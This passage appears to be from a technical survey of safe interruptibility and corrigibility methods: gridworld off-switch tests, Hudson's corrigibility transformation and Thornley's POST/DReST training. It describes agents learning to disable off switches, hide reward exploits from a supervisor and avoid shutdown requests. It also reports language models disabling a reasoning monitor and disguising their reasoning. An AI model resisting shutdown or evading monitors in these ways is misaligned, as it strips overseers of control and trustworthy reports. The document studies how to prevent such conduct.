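$$y=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the task itself ended}\\ r+\gamma\hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

*Bootstrapping* means building a target from the learner's own estimate of later reward. The proposal is to keep bootstrapping at the point where the trainer cuts off the run.

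Keeping the next state's value when a run is cut off has the form of indifference compensation. Suppose a step gives reward $r$ and leads to a state with value $v$, where the trainer cuts off the run with probability $p$. If the code treats a cut-off as an ending, the average target is $r+(1-p)\gamma v$, so the learner comes to prefer actions that make a cut-off less likely. If the code keeps the next state's value, and the estimate is right, the average target is $r+\gamma v$, which doesn't depend on $p$. Treating the cut-off as a real ending and adding a final reward of $\gamma\hat V(s')$ would give the same update. With an estimate of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, that reward is 9, the same as the Sarsa bonus.

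This comparison rests on the formulas alone. Pardo and colleagues were writing about time limits and don't draw it, but they do say that the method is valid for any early termination that doesn't come from the task. That description would also cover an operator's stop.

Their experiments show that the distinction affects what agents learn. In a small grid, one goal was worth 50 points and another 20, each move subtracted 1 point, and runs lasted at most three steps. A Q-learning agent that treated cut-offs as endings always headed for the nearer goal. When the update still included the value of the last state, the agent headed for the more valuable goal.

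They also trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with PPO. With bootstrapping at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps after training on runs of only 200. PPO is an on-policy policy-gradient method. So for interruptions that end a run, bootstrapping provides the kind of correction that Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about, though without a proof that it leads to the optimal policy.

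When the time limit was part of the task and Hopper could see how much time was left, it learned instead to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining some distance and then falling over. This is sensible if nothing after the limit counts, but it also shows how readily an agent plans around a stop that its training treats as part of the environment.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) later tested bootstrapping on other simulated bodies. It reports significant improvements, especially for two bodies whose runs often reached the time limit, and describes the practice as often overlooked or left undocumented.

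Pardo and colleagues caution that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. Inaccurate critics, discussed earlier, are therefore a problem for shutdown here too, and the trainer still has to read the critic's value estimate in the last state before the button press.

### Several agents learning together

Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's car in front of Bob's. Each car gets a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely and accept the small penalty. Adam still has full control of his own car, but he doesn't dare slow down when there is snow on the road and he needs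 to.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't fit this case, because it compares each agent with an optimal policy. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and they may never settle on a stable combination. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of the learning process. It has two conditions:

1. The agents keep trying every action in every state, even as $\theta$ rises to 1.
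2. Given the current Q-values, the state and the actions taken, the next update does not depend on $\theta$.

Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they can observe. Suppose two robots earn a reward of 10 if both lift a table and nothing if only one lifts, and the first robot can instead earn 6 by sweeping the floor. The operators stop the second robot half the time. If the first robot sees only its own actions, it learns that lifting is worth 5 and switches to sweeping. If it sees both robots' actions, it can keep one estimate for "both lift", which is 10, and another for "I lift and the other stops", which is 0. The interruptions then affect how often it updates each estimate, but not the values it learns.

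El Mhamdi and colleagues call agents of the second kind *joint action learners* and prove that they have the property under suitable update rules, which include Q-learning but not ordinary Sarsa. *Independent learners*, which see only their own actions, can lack it even in games with a single state. The remedy is to give these agents a signal that marks interruptions and to remove the affected experiences before the agents learn from them. In the table example, the first robot would discard every attempt in which the operators stopped its partner, and its estimate for lifting would return to 10.

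This seems to conflict with Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deleting interrupted runs. El Mhamdi and colleagues address that warning in their setting by proving that the remaining experiences have the same transition probabilities as uninterrupted play. Interruptions can still bias even agents that meet the definition by pushing them towards some states more than others. If the game has several stable outcomes, this can influence which one they reach.

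### The off-switch gridworld

The best-known test of these ideas comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments for safety problems. In the one with an off switch, the agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent. If interrupted, the agent stays there until the run ends at 100 steps and keeps losing a point each step. A button disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour.

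An interrupted run therefore scores −100, so an agent that maximises average reward will make the detour. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that ignores the button, and they measured this with a second score hidden from the agent. That score counts reward only from uninterrupted runs, so the detour can only lower it. They call the score an imperfect stand-in for Orseau and Armstrong's definition. The score can fail, for instance, if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

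They tested two deep-learning agents of the time. A2C is an on-policy actor-critic method, and Rainbow is an off-policy method that extends Q-learning to neural networks. They trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button, which lowered its hidden score by only 4. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

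Rainbow's result depended on which action the training code recorded. When the agent tried to go left towards the goal from the interruption tile, the interruption replaced its action with "up", which moved it into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to alter their implementation so that Rainbow recorded "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left from that tile often fails, treating the interruption as a property of the corridor. They also switched off a common feature of Rainbow, adding up rewards over several steps before using an estimate, because it makes the learning partly on-policy.

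A second environment shows the drawback of ignoring interruptions. On its way to a gold coin worth 50, the agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5, but drinking it makes the agent move at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the state after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold. With a Sarsa update instead of Q-learning, it learned to avoid the whisky.

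Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated both tests with four algorithms in a smaller version of the whisky environment. *Virtual Sarsa*, like Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action from the agent's own policy. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent actually carried out. The fourth algorithm, an *evolution strategy*, tries out variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn the most reward.

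| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward of whole runs | Yes | No |

The results for Q-learning and Empirical Sarsa agree with those of 2017. The result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain because individual runs switched between strategies late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. It matters because Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn off-policy or on-policy, yet Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still leaves the switch alone. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the deciding factor is the objective an algorithm satisfies at convergence. If that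 objective refers to the actions the agent would choose, overrides don't affect it.

They also built an environment where the override depends on the agent's whole policy. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, it gets 0 for doing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the real task, it gets 2 for doing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before the agent can act in the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy does in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3.

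In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, exploited the flaw in both places and were caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody would stop it, and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which exploits the flaw in the real task but not in the simulation. An agent that learns from overrides can therefore learn to look harmless. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite receiving the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

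The off-switch gridworld is still used, and Hudson built one of his recent experiments on it. But it has only one button and one interruption tile, and its agents start with no knowledge of either, so it tests a learning rule rather than a capable agent's attitude to shutdown.

### When the button is part of the world

All of these guarantees cover interruptions that replace the agent's actions. A real shutdown may instead change the agent's state. Cutting the power, for example, puts the robot in a new state, "off", where even the best action is worth 0.

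The Q-values are then those of the uncompensated robot in the first section, 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it. A Q-learning robot that tries both often enough will learn to disable the button. Off-policy learning does not prevent this, because the shutdown is now a consequence of the robot's choice, and Q-learning learns the consequences of choices. In the same way, the Q-learning agent of Pardo and colleagues settled for the nearer goal when its training data recorded cut-offs as endings.

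Letting the agent see the button does no harm by itself. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the decision to interrupt can depend on the current state, so the state may show that somebody has pressed the button. But the effect of the press must stay out of the state transitions, so Orseau and Armstrong count $I$ and $\theta$ as parts of the agent, not of its environment.

Langlois and Everitt show that the designer can sometimes choose how an override affects learning. If the training data contain the action the agent intended instead of the one it carried out, the same override becomes part of the environment. A Q-learning agent would then learn to avoid the whisky and, by the same reasoning, to disable the off switch. A designer could get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the executed action when an operator overrides the agent and the intended action when the agent is damaged.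 This works only when the change to an action depends solely on what the policy does in the current state, which excludes the supervisor who checks the agent's policy in simulation.

Hudson criticises safe interruptibility for requiring state spaces that exclude both the agent and the shutdown signals, and says that Holtman's correction has a similar problem. The objection about signals seems too strong, since the initiation function can read them from the state. The objection about the agent is harder to answer, because the scheme assumes that the agent's actions cannot affect the software that carries out the interruption. A capable agent that models its own hardware could represent an override as a signal travelling along a wire, and predict what would happen if it cut the wire.

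The choice that Langlois and Everitt describe partly answers Hudson's criticism, although they published it earlier. A trainer who controls the training data can record the imposed action, or keep the value of the last state when the power goes off, and the agent will then learn nothing from the updates about avoiding shutdown. But this only affects what the agent learns from those records. An agent that learns from other sources how its shutdown works, and plans with that knowledge, can still find a reason to prevent it.

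## Rewarding actions by their value if the update were refused

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* is meant for an agent that knows how its shutdown works and can plan around it. The developers let the agent refuse any shutdown without penalty, and they reward each action by the value it would have if the agent refused. They add a small bonus for accepting. The method dates from October 2025, and Hudson presented it as a poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The August 2026 version includes a test with language models.

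The method covers any change to the agent's *goal*, meaning its reward function and discount factor, and treats shutdown as one such change. It applies only to updates that arrive through *designated channels*, such as a shutdown button the developers set up. The agent can still have reason to avoid other changes, such as a thief cutting its power.

### Four changes to the goal

In the earlier example of the robot at its bench, finishing is worth 10. Without compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and disabling it is worth 9.

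Hudson first sets the discount factor to 0 and makes the reward for each action its Q-value under the original goal. The robot now maximises only the reward for its current action. It still disables the button, because it still gets 9 for doing so and 5 for leaving it alone. But later rewards lost to a shutdown no longer count, so the whole incentive to resist now comes from the immediate reward, which a designer can alter.

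The second change lets the robot refuse an update without losing any reward. Each action now has two parts, a *base action* (such as disabling the button) and a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives during it. Pressing the button only requests an update. Leaving the button alone and refusing is worth 10, while disabling it is worth 9, so the robot no longer interferes with the button and refuses the update when somebody presses it.

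Next, the designer gives the robot the refusal value whether it accepts or refuses the update. Leaving the button alone then yields 10, and disabling it yields 9. The robot still prefers to leave the button alone and is now indifferent between accepting and refusing.

Finally, a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting breaks the tie. With $\delta=0.5$, the four steps give these rewards:

| Choice at the bench | Short-sighted goal | With free refusal | Refusal value for both | With the bonus |
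|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, accept | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Leave the button, refuse | not available | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the button, accept | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Disable the button, refuse | not available | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Write $a_1$ for taking base action $a$ and accepting, and $a_0$ for taking it and refusing. The transformed reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\,\mathbb{1}[i=1],$$

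where $\mathbb{1}[i=1]$ is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the value of refusing now and then doing whatever is best for the original goal $G$, even though the agent will in fact go on pursuing the transformed goal.

The robot gets the bonus $\delta$ for deciding to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one, as it could with a fixed reward given only when a shutdown happens. The size of $\delta$ doesn't have to match any other quantity, because every base action has an accepting version and the bonus raises the value of all those versions equally.

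Sometimes the original goal would favour accepting the update, for example when the update also makes the agent more capable. In that case, Hudson suggests rewarding the agent with the higher of the values of accepting and refusing, $\max_i Q_G(s,a_i)$, instead of the value of refusing.

The transformation also removes a fault in Soares and colleagues' formula, which gave their agent a reason to build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands on tails. Hudson's construction averages over all the worlds in which the agent refuses, whether or not the button is pressed. The coin's value is then 5 with or without the arm, so any effort spent building the arm is wasted.

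### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if its best actions would stay the same even if designated updates stopped affecting the goal. This has to hold for every set of future states in which the updates might stop working. An agent with such a goal never picks an action because that action avoids a designated update.

A goal is *basic* if it depends only on what happens in the outside world and not on which goal the agent has. The main theorem is that for any basic goal $G$, the transformed goal $G_C$ is corrigible. This is because an agent with a discount factor of 0 compares only the rewards for its present options. Those rewards are calculated as if the agent refuses updates, so making the updates ineffective does not change them.

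The theorem's second part is about performance, and it needs a further condition. An action has to affect the outside world in the same way whatever goal the agent has, apart from some extra chance that the agent's present goal persists. Let $T$ be the time of the first update request and $V_{G,T}$ the expected original reward up to then. If two agents with the goals $G$ and $G_C$ break ties between base actions in the same way, then

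$$V_{G,T}(\text{agent with goal }G_C)=V_{G,T}(\text{agent with goal }G).$$

The transformed agent may earn more than an ordinary agent that has no way to refuse. In runs where no request arrives, the ordinary robot disables the button and earns 9, while the transformed robot leaves the button alone and earns 10.

The condition fails if people can tell what an agent's goal is and treat the agent accordingly. Hudson expects this to favour the transformed agent, because people would probably cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction. That seems plausible for human operators but is less clear for a rival or an attacker, who might find an agent that accepts updates an attractive target.

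Until the first update request, the agent acts as though no update will ever take effect, as it does under ordinary utility indifference. It won't leave things in order for its successor or avoid starting a project that only it can finish, unless the original goal gives it a reason to.

Hudson proves several related results:

- The theorem still holds when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings, as long as it can observe its own goal.
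- The transformed agent also has no reason to avoid being stopped halfway through an action. Its reward depends on what it chose, and nothing that happens during the action can change it.
- No other corrigible goal earns more of the original reward, if we measure that reward in a world where designated updates have no effect.

He also shows that short-sightedness is hard to avoid. Suppose every action has an alternative that raises the likelihood of an update by more than it changes anything else. Then any goal that tolerates interruptions partway through an action must reward the choice itself, regardless of the outcome.

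### Preventing an update at no cost

Under the theorem, the robot has a reason to leave the button alone only if disabling it reduces the robot's reward. If disabling it didn't, both accepting choices in the table would earn 10.5 and the robot might pick either. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and asks developers to set up the update channels so that disrupting them loses at least a little reward. Armstrong's original proposal relied on the same kind of loss.

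An agent can also prevent a request from arriving as a side effect of something it does for another reason. Carey's detour around the button state was worth 10.1, and the direct route 10. Both values assume that nobody stops the robot, so they are also the values if the update were refused, and the transformed robot takes the detour because it is worth more. The robot is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, since it would take the detour even if the button did nothing, but the operators lose their chance to stop it.

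Likewise, if the chatbot that Carey and Everitt describe can keep the user talking for longer by steering the conversation away from a shutdown request, steering has the higher refusal value. Hudson says that the transformation makes the agent obey, but that the motive to keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown has to come from the original goal. He suggests that research on making agents more conservative might help limit such side effects. The transformation therefore removes one motive for escaping oversight, and a developer has to look for the others in the task itself.

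### Agents that the agent creates

An agent that accepts updates is of little use if it delegates its work to a helper that does not accept them, like the machinery that did not respond to the shutdown button in the example from Soares and colleagues.

Hudson extends the transformation in two steps. First, the agent also gets the power to refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, including any that those agents create in turn. A helper that people can correct is then worth as much to the original goal as one they can't, if both do equally good work, because the refusal values assume that nobody corrects either. Second, the designer subtracts a penalty for creating an agent that lacks this property. Let $A_{\text{NRC}}$ be the set of actions that create such agents. The penalised reward is

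$$R_P(s,a)=Q_G(s,a)-\delta_P\,\mathbb{1}[a\in A_{\text{NRC}}],$$

where $\delta_P$ is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values under the original goal. The designer then transforms this penalised goal as before.

Suppose working alone is worth 10 to the robot, building a helper that obeys the button is worth 11, and building one that ignores it is worth 12 because it takes less effort. If the robot's worst option is disabling the button, worth 9, the Q-values span 3 and a penalty of 4 is enough. The penalty lowers the value of building the disobedient helper to 8, so the robot builds the obedient one.

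Hudson proves that the resulting goal is corrigible and passes corrigibility on. He says the transformation has no performance penalty when nobody requests an update, but the theorem compares the transformed agent with one that already has the penalised goal. Relative to the original goal, the robot in this example gives up 1.

Defining the set $A_{\text{NRC}}$ is the harder problem. The theorem assumes that the designer knows which actions belong to it, and Hudson leaves a full definition of creating an agent to later work. For now he suggests approximating the set by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss actions such as writing a long prompt for an existing model or paying another company's system to do a job. For similar reasons, Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for interfering with the button.

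### Where estimation errors cancel

In most tasks nobody can calculate $Q_G(s,a_0)$, so a critic has to estimate it. Suppose the critic's estimate for base action $a$ is wrong by $e(a)$. The rewards for accepting and refusing are then

$$Q_G(s,a_0)+e(a)+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad Q_G(s,a_0)+e(a).$$

Accepting the update gives the agent $\delta$ more reward than refusing it, however wrong the critic's estimate is. If the critic values the robot's task at 3 or 300 instead of 10, the robot still does better by accepting. With ordinary compensation, the trainer adds the estimate to the reward only in interrupted runs. Here the agent receives the estimate whether it accepts or refuses, and the designer sets the bonus for accepting as a constant.

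The choice between base actions has no such protection. The robot disables the button if the estimate for disabling it is higher than the estimate for leaving it alone, which happens when

$$e(\text{disable})-e(\text{leave})>1.$$

If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the robot disables the button about 24% of the time. In those cases it would still choose to accept any request, but no request could reach it.

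Two estimates for the same state from the same network will probably share much of their error, and the shared part cancels when they are compared. With a correlation of 0.9, the robot disables the button about 1.3% of the time if doing so loses a full point, but about 41% of the time if it loses only 0.1. The penalty has to be large compared with the critic's errors about the difference between two actions, so a small one of the kind the footnote asks for isn't enough in practice.

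This gets worse when the robot has many ways to interfere. If it has ten ways to disable the button, each losing 1 and each with an independent error, the highest of their estimated values averages about 10.54, which is more than the value of leaving the button alone.

These errors are accidental, and on average they favour interference no more than any other useless action. Missing data, however, can produce an error that does favour it. The shortcut described earlier earns 30 in a way the operators would never allow. If the robot can also take it out of sight, hiding reduces the reward to 29. With accurate refusal values, the robot takes the shortcut openly, because 30 is more than 29, and shuts down when the operators ask. But if the operators have stopped every open attempt, the critic has no finished open runs to learn from and may still estimate their value at 10. Hidden attempts do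 finish, so the critic learns that they are worth 29. The robot then hides, which is the behaviour the transformation was meant to remove.

### Learning what refusal is worth

To avoid this, the critic needs some runs in which the agent receives a request and carries on. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes, so Hudson uses each such run to update both estimates. These runs are rare only in situations where operators nearly always intervene. For those, he suggests that a decision to accept should take effect only some of the time during training, so that the critic also learns what follows a refusal.

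This requirement is awkward because the critic has to learn about ignored shutdowns from an agent that ignores some of them. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme has a similar period of partial obedience. In a simulation, the harm is limited. In the real world, a developer could start from a pretrained model that already predicts the consequences of its actions fairly well, so training would need fewer refused requests, though still some. It also helps if refusals are random and independent. If one request in a hundred is refused, two in a row are refused only once in ten thousand cases, so operators who repeat an urgent request will almost always succeed, although repeating it helps little if the first refusal has already caused the damage.

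The method also depends on refusals working. Suppose operators who meet a refusal try to cut the power instead, and succeed with probability $q$. Leaving the button alone and refusing is then worth $10-5q$, which is less than 9 when $q$ is above 0.2, so the robot goes back to disabling the button. A developer who wants an emergency switch that the agent can't refuse must therefore either designate it as a channel and let the agent refuse it during training, or accept that the agent has a reason to avoid it. Alternatively, the critic could estimate value only from refusals that succeed. This works best if nearly all refusals succeed, since otherwise the estimate again comes from a small and unusual set of runs.

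The formula suggests an agent that takes the option with the highest value, as in Q-learning, so the method has to be adapted for policy-gradient training. Hudson's algorithm does this by sampling several actions in a state, scoring each with the transformed reward, and using the average score, weighted by each action's probability, as the baseline. If the robot starts by giving each of its four choices a probability of 0.25, the baseline is 9.75. Leaving the button alone scores 0.75 above the baseline if the robot accepts and 0.25 above if it refuses. Disabling the button scores 0.25 below the baseline if the robot accepts and 0.75 below if it refuses. The probability of leaving the button alone and accepting therefore rises fastest during training.

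The transformation needs no new kind of optimiser, but it relies much more on the critic. The critic's estimates now serve as the reward and not just as a baseline, so its errors about base actions directly affect what the policy learns. A language model's action may be a long stretch of text, which a critic that estimates state values could score using the values of the text before and after the action.

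Each training step changes the network, so it is itself an update that the agent can refuse. The algorithm therefore stores experience in a buffer and adjusts the parameters only when the agent next chooses an accepting action. Under this rule, a policy that always refused would never learn to stop refusing. Hudson proposes scoring both the accepting and refusing versions of every sampled action, so that each training step favours acceptance. He also starts the networks in his experiments with some probability of accepting.

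Perhaps the deepest objection is that training may not produce an agent that pursues its reward at all. Hudson thinks the transformation would still help. In every state, the version of an action that accepts updates gets more reward than the version that refuses, and training doesn't reinforce giving up reward to avoid an update. A network that has only learned habits should therefore learn the habit of accepting. He adds that networks may be short-sighted by default and would then need a training signal to develop long-term goals. That is harder to accept for a model pretrained on human writing, which is full of people making long-term plans. The rest of the argument is about what training reinforces, and it depends on the critic being right about base actions.

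### Two tests in gridworlds

Hudson tested the transformation with small neural networks in two grid environments. The first extends the off-switch gridworld. To reach a goal worth 32, the agent has to cross two tiles, each of which triggers a shutdown 90% of the time. One tile is a designated channel and sends a shutdown request that the agent can refuse. The agent can't refuse a shutdown from the other tile, which is undesignated. Each tile has a button that disables it. The intended behaviour is to disable the undesignated tile, walk over the designated one, and shut down if asked.

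He compared five training setups: a standard actor-critic agent, two versions of it with an extra reward for accepting a shutdown (2 in one, 128 in the other), an agent that could not refuse, and the transformation with a bonus of 8. For each setup he trained 64 networks from different random seeds. Every network first practised the optimal path for 512 episodes while refusing shutdowns, then trained on 1,024 episodes of its own. In the tests, each network took its most probable action at every step.

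| Training setup | Accepted shutdown, both tiles on | Accepted shutdown, only designated tile on | Disabled designated tile, both on | Disabled designated tile, only it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89.06% | 92.19% | 3.12% | 0% |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 9.38% | 9.38% | 10.94% | 0% |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 6.25% | 7.81% | 10.94% | 0% |
| Standard actor-critic | 6.25% | 7.81% | 10.94% | 0% |
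| Cannot refuse | 0% | 1.56% | 62.50% | 79.69% |

The transformed agents accepted 57 and 59 shutdowns in 64 tests and never refused a request. Requests came only 90% of the time, so an agent that accepted every request would be expected to shut down about 58 times. With both tiles on, the other seven runs all reached the goal, so the undesignated tile stopped none of them. With the designated tile off, the transformed agents always reached the goal.

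The agents that could not refuse mostly learned to disable the designated tile, as the theory predicts for an agent that has no way to refuse without a penalty. They also performed worse, reaching the goal in 62.5% of tests that started with only the designated tile off.

The comparison with the large shutdown reward is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. A reward of 128 is four times what the goal is worth, so an agent that had learned the task properly would accept every request. In theory, it would even keep stepping back onto the tile until a request came. But these agents refused in 75% of tests with both tiles on and in about 83% with only the designated tile on. They started out practised in refusing, and most evidently never learned what accepting was worth. An agent gets the large reward only when it accepts a request it has actually received, whereas it gets the transformation's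 bonus at every step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks learn the transformed reward quickly from a bad start, but it doesn't show how a fully trained agent with a fixed shutdown reward would behave, which is predicted here only from theory.

The second experiment replaces shutdown with a change of goal. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it triggers an update request 90% of the time. If the agent accepts, control passes to a policy trained to pick ripe fruit and avoid unripe fruit. The agent is meant to pick fruit as if none of it were supervised, and to accept the update when requested.

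The setups were the same, except that the extra rewards for accepting were 1 and 64 and the transformation's bonus was 2. All of them started from a network pretrained on about 131,000 short episodes without updates, followed by about 16,000 episodes in their own setup. Hudson repeated this with 32 seeds and tested each agent in 1,024 random grids for 32 steps, with fruit on 60%, 40% or 20% of the tiles near trees. The acceptance rates were:

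| Training setup | Fruit on 60% of tiles | Fruit on 40% | Fruit on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 97.67% | 98.19% | 94.96% |
| Reward of 64 for updates | 96.41% | 88.01% | 74.41% |
| Cannot refuse | 29.98% | 47.86% | 64.50% |
| Standard actor-critic | 5.13% | 5.01% | 5.14% |

The small reward made almost no difference, and agents trained with it refused updates as often as the standard agents. The agents that could not refuse learned to stay away from supervised fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, they picked 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit per test, compared with 7.82 for the standard agents. They also picked fewer pieces of ripe fruit, 5.44 compared with 8.09.

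This time the large reward worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but fell behind as fruit became scarce. Hudson gives two explanations, which are hard to reconcile: agents trained with the large reward often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one, and they received the reward too rarely to learn from it well. With fruit on 20% of tiles, the average time to an update was 2.39 steps for these agents and 3.07 for the transformed ones, and they picked fewer ripe fruit (0.90 compared with 1.31), as one would expect if some of them were seeking updates. But fewer of them got an update at all, which fits the second explanation better. Each explanation may be true of different agents.

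Hudson also measured how far each agent's action probabilities were from those of an agent trained without any updates, and the transformed agents were closest. This distance matters more than the acceptance rate alone, since an agent that seeks out updates can also accept nearly all of them.

In both experiments, the designers supplied a refusal that always worked, and ignoring a request did no harm. The networks were also too small to plan a way around their oversight. The experiments therefore test the easy part of the problem, which is whether a network can learn the transformed reward when accurate refusal values are readily available.

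### A test by prompting language models

The August 2026 version adds an experiment with three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each model got 64 programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting the tests, along with a warning that a monitor would read its reasoning and stop it if it was caught. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned a way to switch off the monitor, the models switched it off in 73.4% of cases on average. When Hudson replaced that goal with a description of the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%, and the rate of attempts to disguise the reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

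The models still exploited the tests about as often as before, in 92.2% of cases compared with 87.0%. The theory predicts this, because the transformation doesn't change the base actions, even bad ones, and only keeps them open to correction.

But the transformed prompt described the goal in words, including that the model should not actually disable the monitor. The drop from 73.4% to 1.0% may therefore be mostly due to the models following instructions. None of the models had been trained on the transformed reward, and no critic estimated the value of refusing. Hudson expects that applying the transformation in training would make the behaviour more robust, but leaves testing this to further experiments.

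## Training agents to have no preference about when they stop

Hudson's transformation still needs a critic to estimate what each base action is worth. Elliott Thornley of MIT proposes training the agent to have no preference between stopping sooner and stopping later, without estimating what it loses by stopping.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the target *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a whole run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The condition has two parts:

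1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when it could have either. It lacks a preference if it would choose at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y.

Suppose a robot can stop after ten minutes or after an hour. In ten minutes it can do work worth 4 or 2, and in an hour it can do work worth 10 or 6. If the robot satisfies POST, it always chooses 4 over 2 and 10 over 6, but it chooses at random between the short run worth 4 and the long run worth 10.

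Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. It is meant to work even if the agent's preferences between runs of the same length are bad, for example if it only wants to make paperclips. He also expects POST to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because a trainer can measure the length of a run directly, while what counts as resisting depends on human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not.

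### Why a lack of preference differs from indifference

An agent that is indifferent between two options values them equally, so any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. An agent that lacks a preference between them may still lack one after the improvement. Thornley's example is a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No utility scale can describe this person's preferences, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint, which have different values. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*.

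With enough raisins in the mint, Thornley would always choose pistachio. But an agent that satisfies POST never prefers one run to another of a different length, however much either run is changed.

This matters when an inaccurate critic estimates the values. If the trainer gives the robot a reward of 13 for shutting down when continuing is worth 10, an indifferent robot comes to prefer shutdown, and whether it presses the button depends on the tolerance band. Raising the value of the shorter run from 10 to 13 doesn't change how a robot that satisfies POST behaves, because its behaviour never depended on the two values being equal.

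An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. If it noticed this, it might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself, and would then no longer satisfy POST. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid bad trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes present choices depend on the past, but Thornley only needs developers to be able to train an agent to do it.

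### From random choices to fixed ones

An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs might seem likely to toss a coin over whether to resist a shutdown. But outside training, an action rarely settles how long a run will be. It only changes the probabilities, so the agent is choosing between *lotteries* over runs. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a rule for these choices called *Neutrality+*. If two lotteries both give a positive probability to every run length in the same finite set $L$, the agent always chooses the one with the higher total $T$. For a lottery X, this total is

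$$T(X)=\sum_{l\in L}u_l(X),$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of X if the run turns out to have length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose disabling the button lowers the robot's utility by 1 in every case and the probability of a shutdown from 50% to 1%. If the robot leaves the button alone, it gets 0 in a run that ends early and 10 in a full run. If it disables the button, it gets −1 and 9. An ordinary maximiser compares 5 with 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 9 = 8.9 and disables the button. Under Neutrality+, the robot compares 0 + 10 = 10 with −1 + 9 = 8 and leaves it alone. If finishing were worth 1,000, it would compare 1,000 with 998 and still leave the button alone. An undercompensated robot, by contrast, has more reason to resist the more it stands to lose.

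### A reward that falls with repetition

Ordinary training tends not to produce random choices, because if an agent can always tell what state it is in, there is a policy without any randomness that earns as much as any other. In Thornley's solution, the trainers put the agent through the same task many times and reduce its reward for repeating a run length, but don't let it observe or remember the lengths it chose before. The agent does best by varying its choices, and without that information it can only vary them at random.

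Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned this idea into a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment. In the $i$-th run, a score of $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where

- $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1,
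- $a$ is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length,
- $k$ is the number of lengths available, and
- $m$ is the best possible score for a run of that length.

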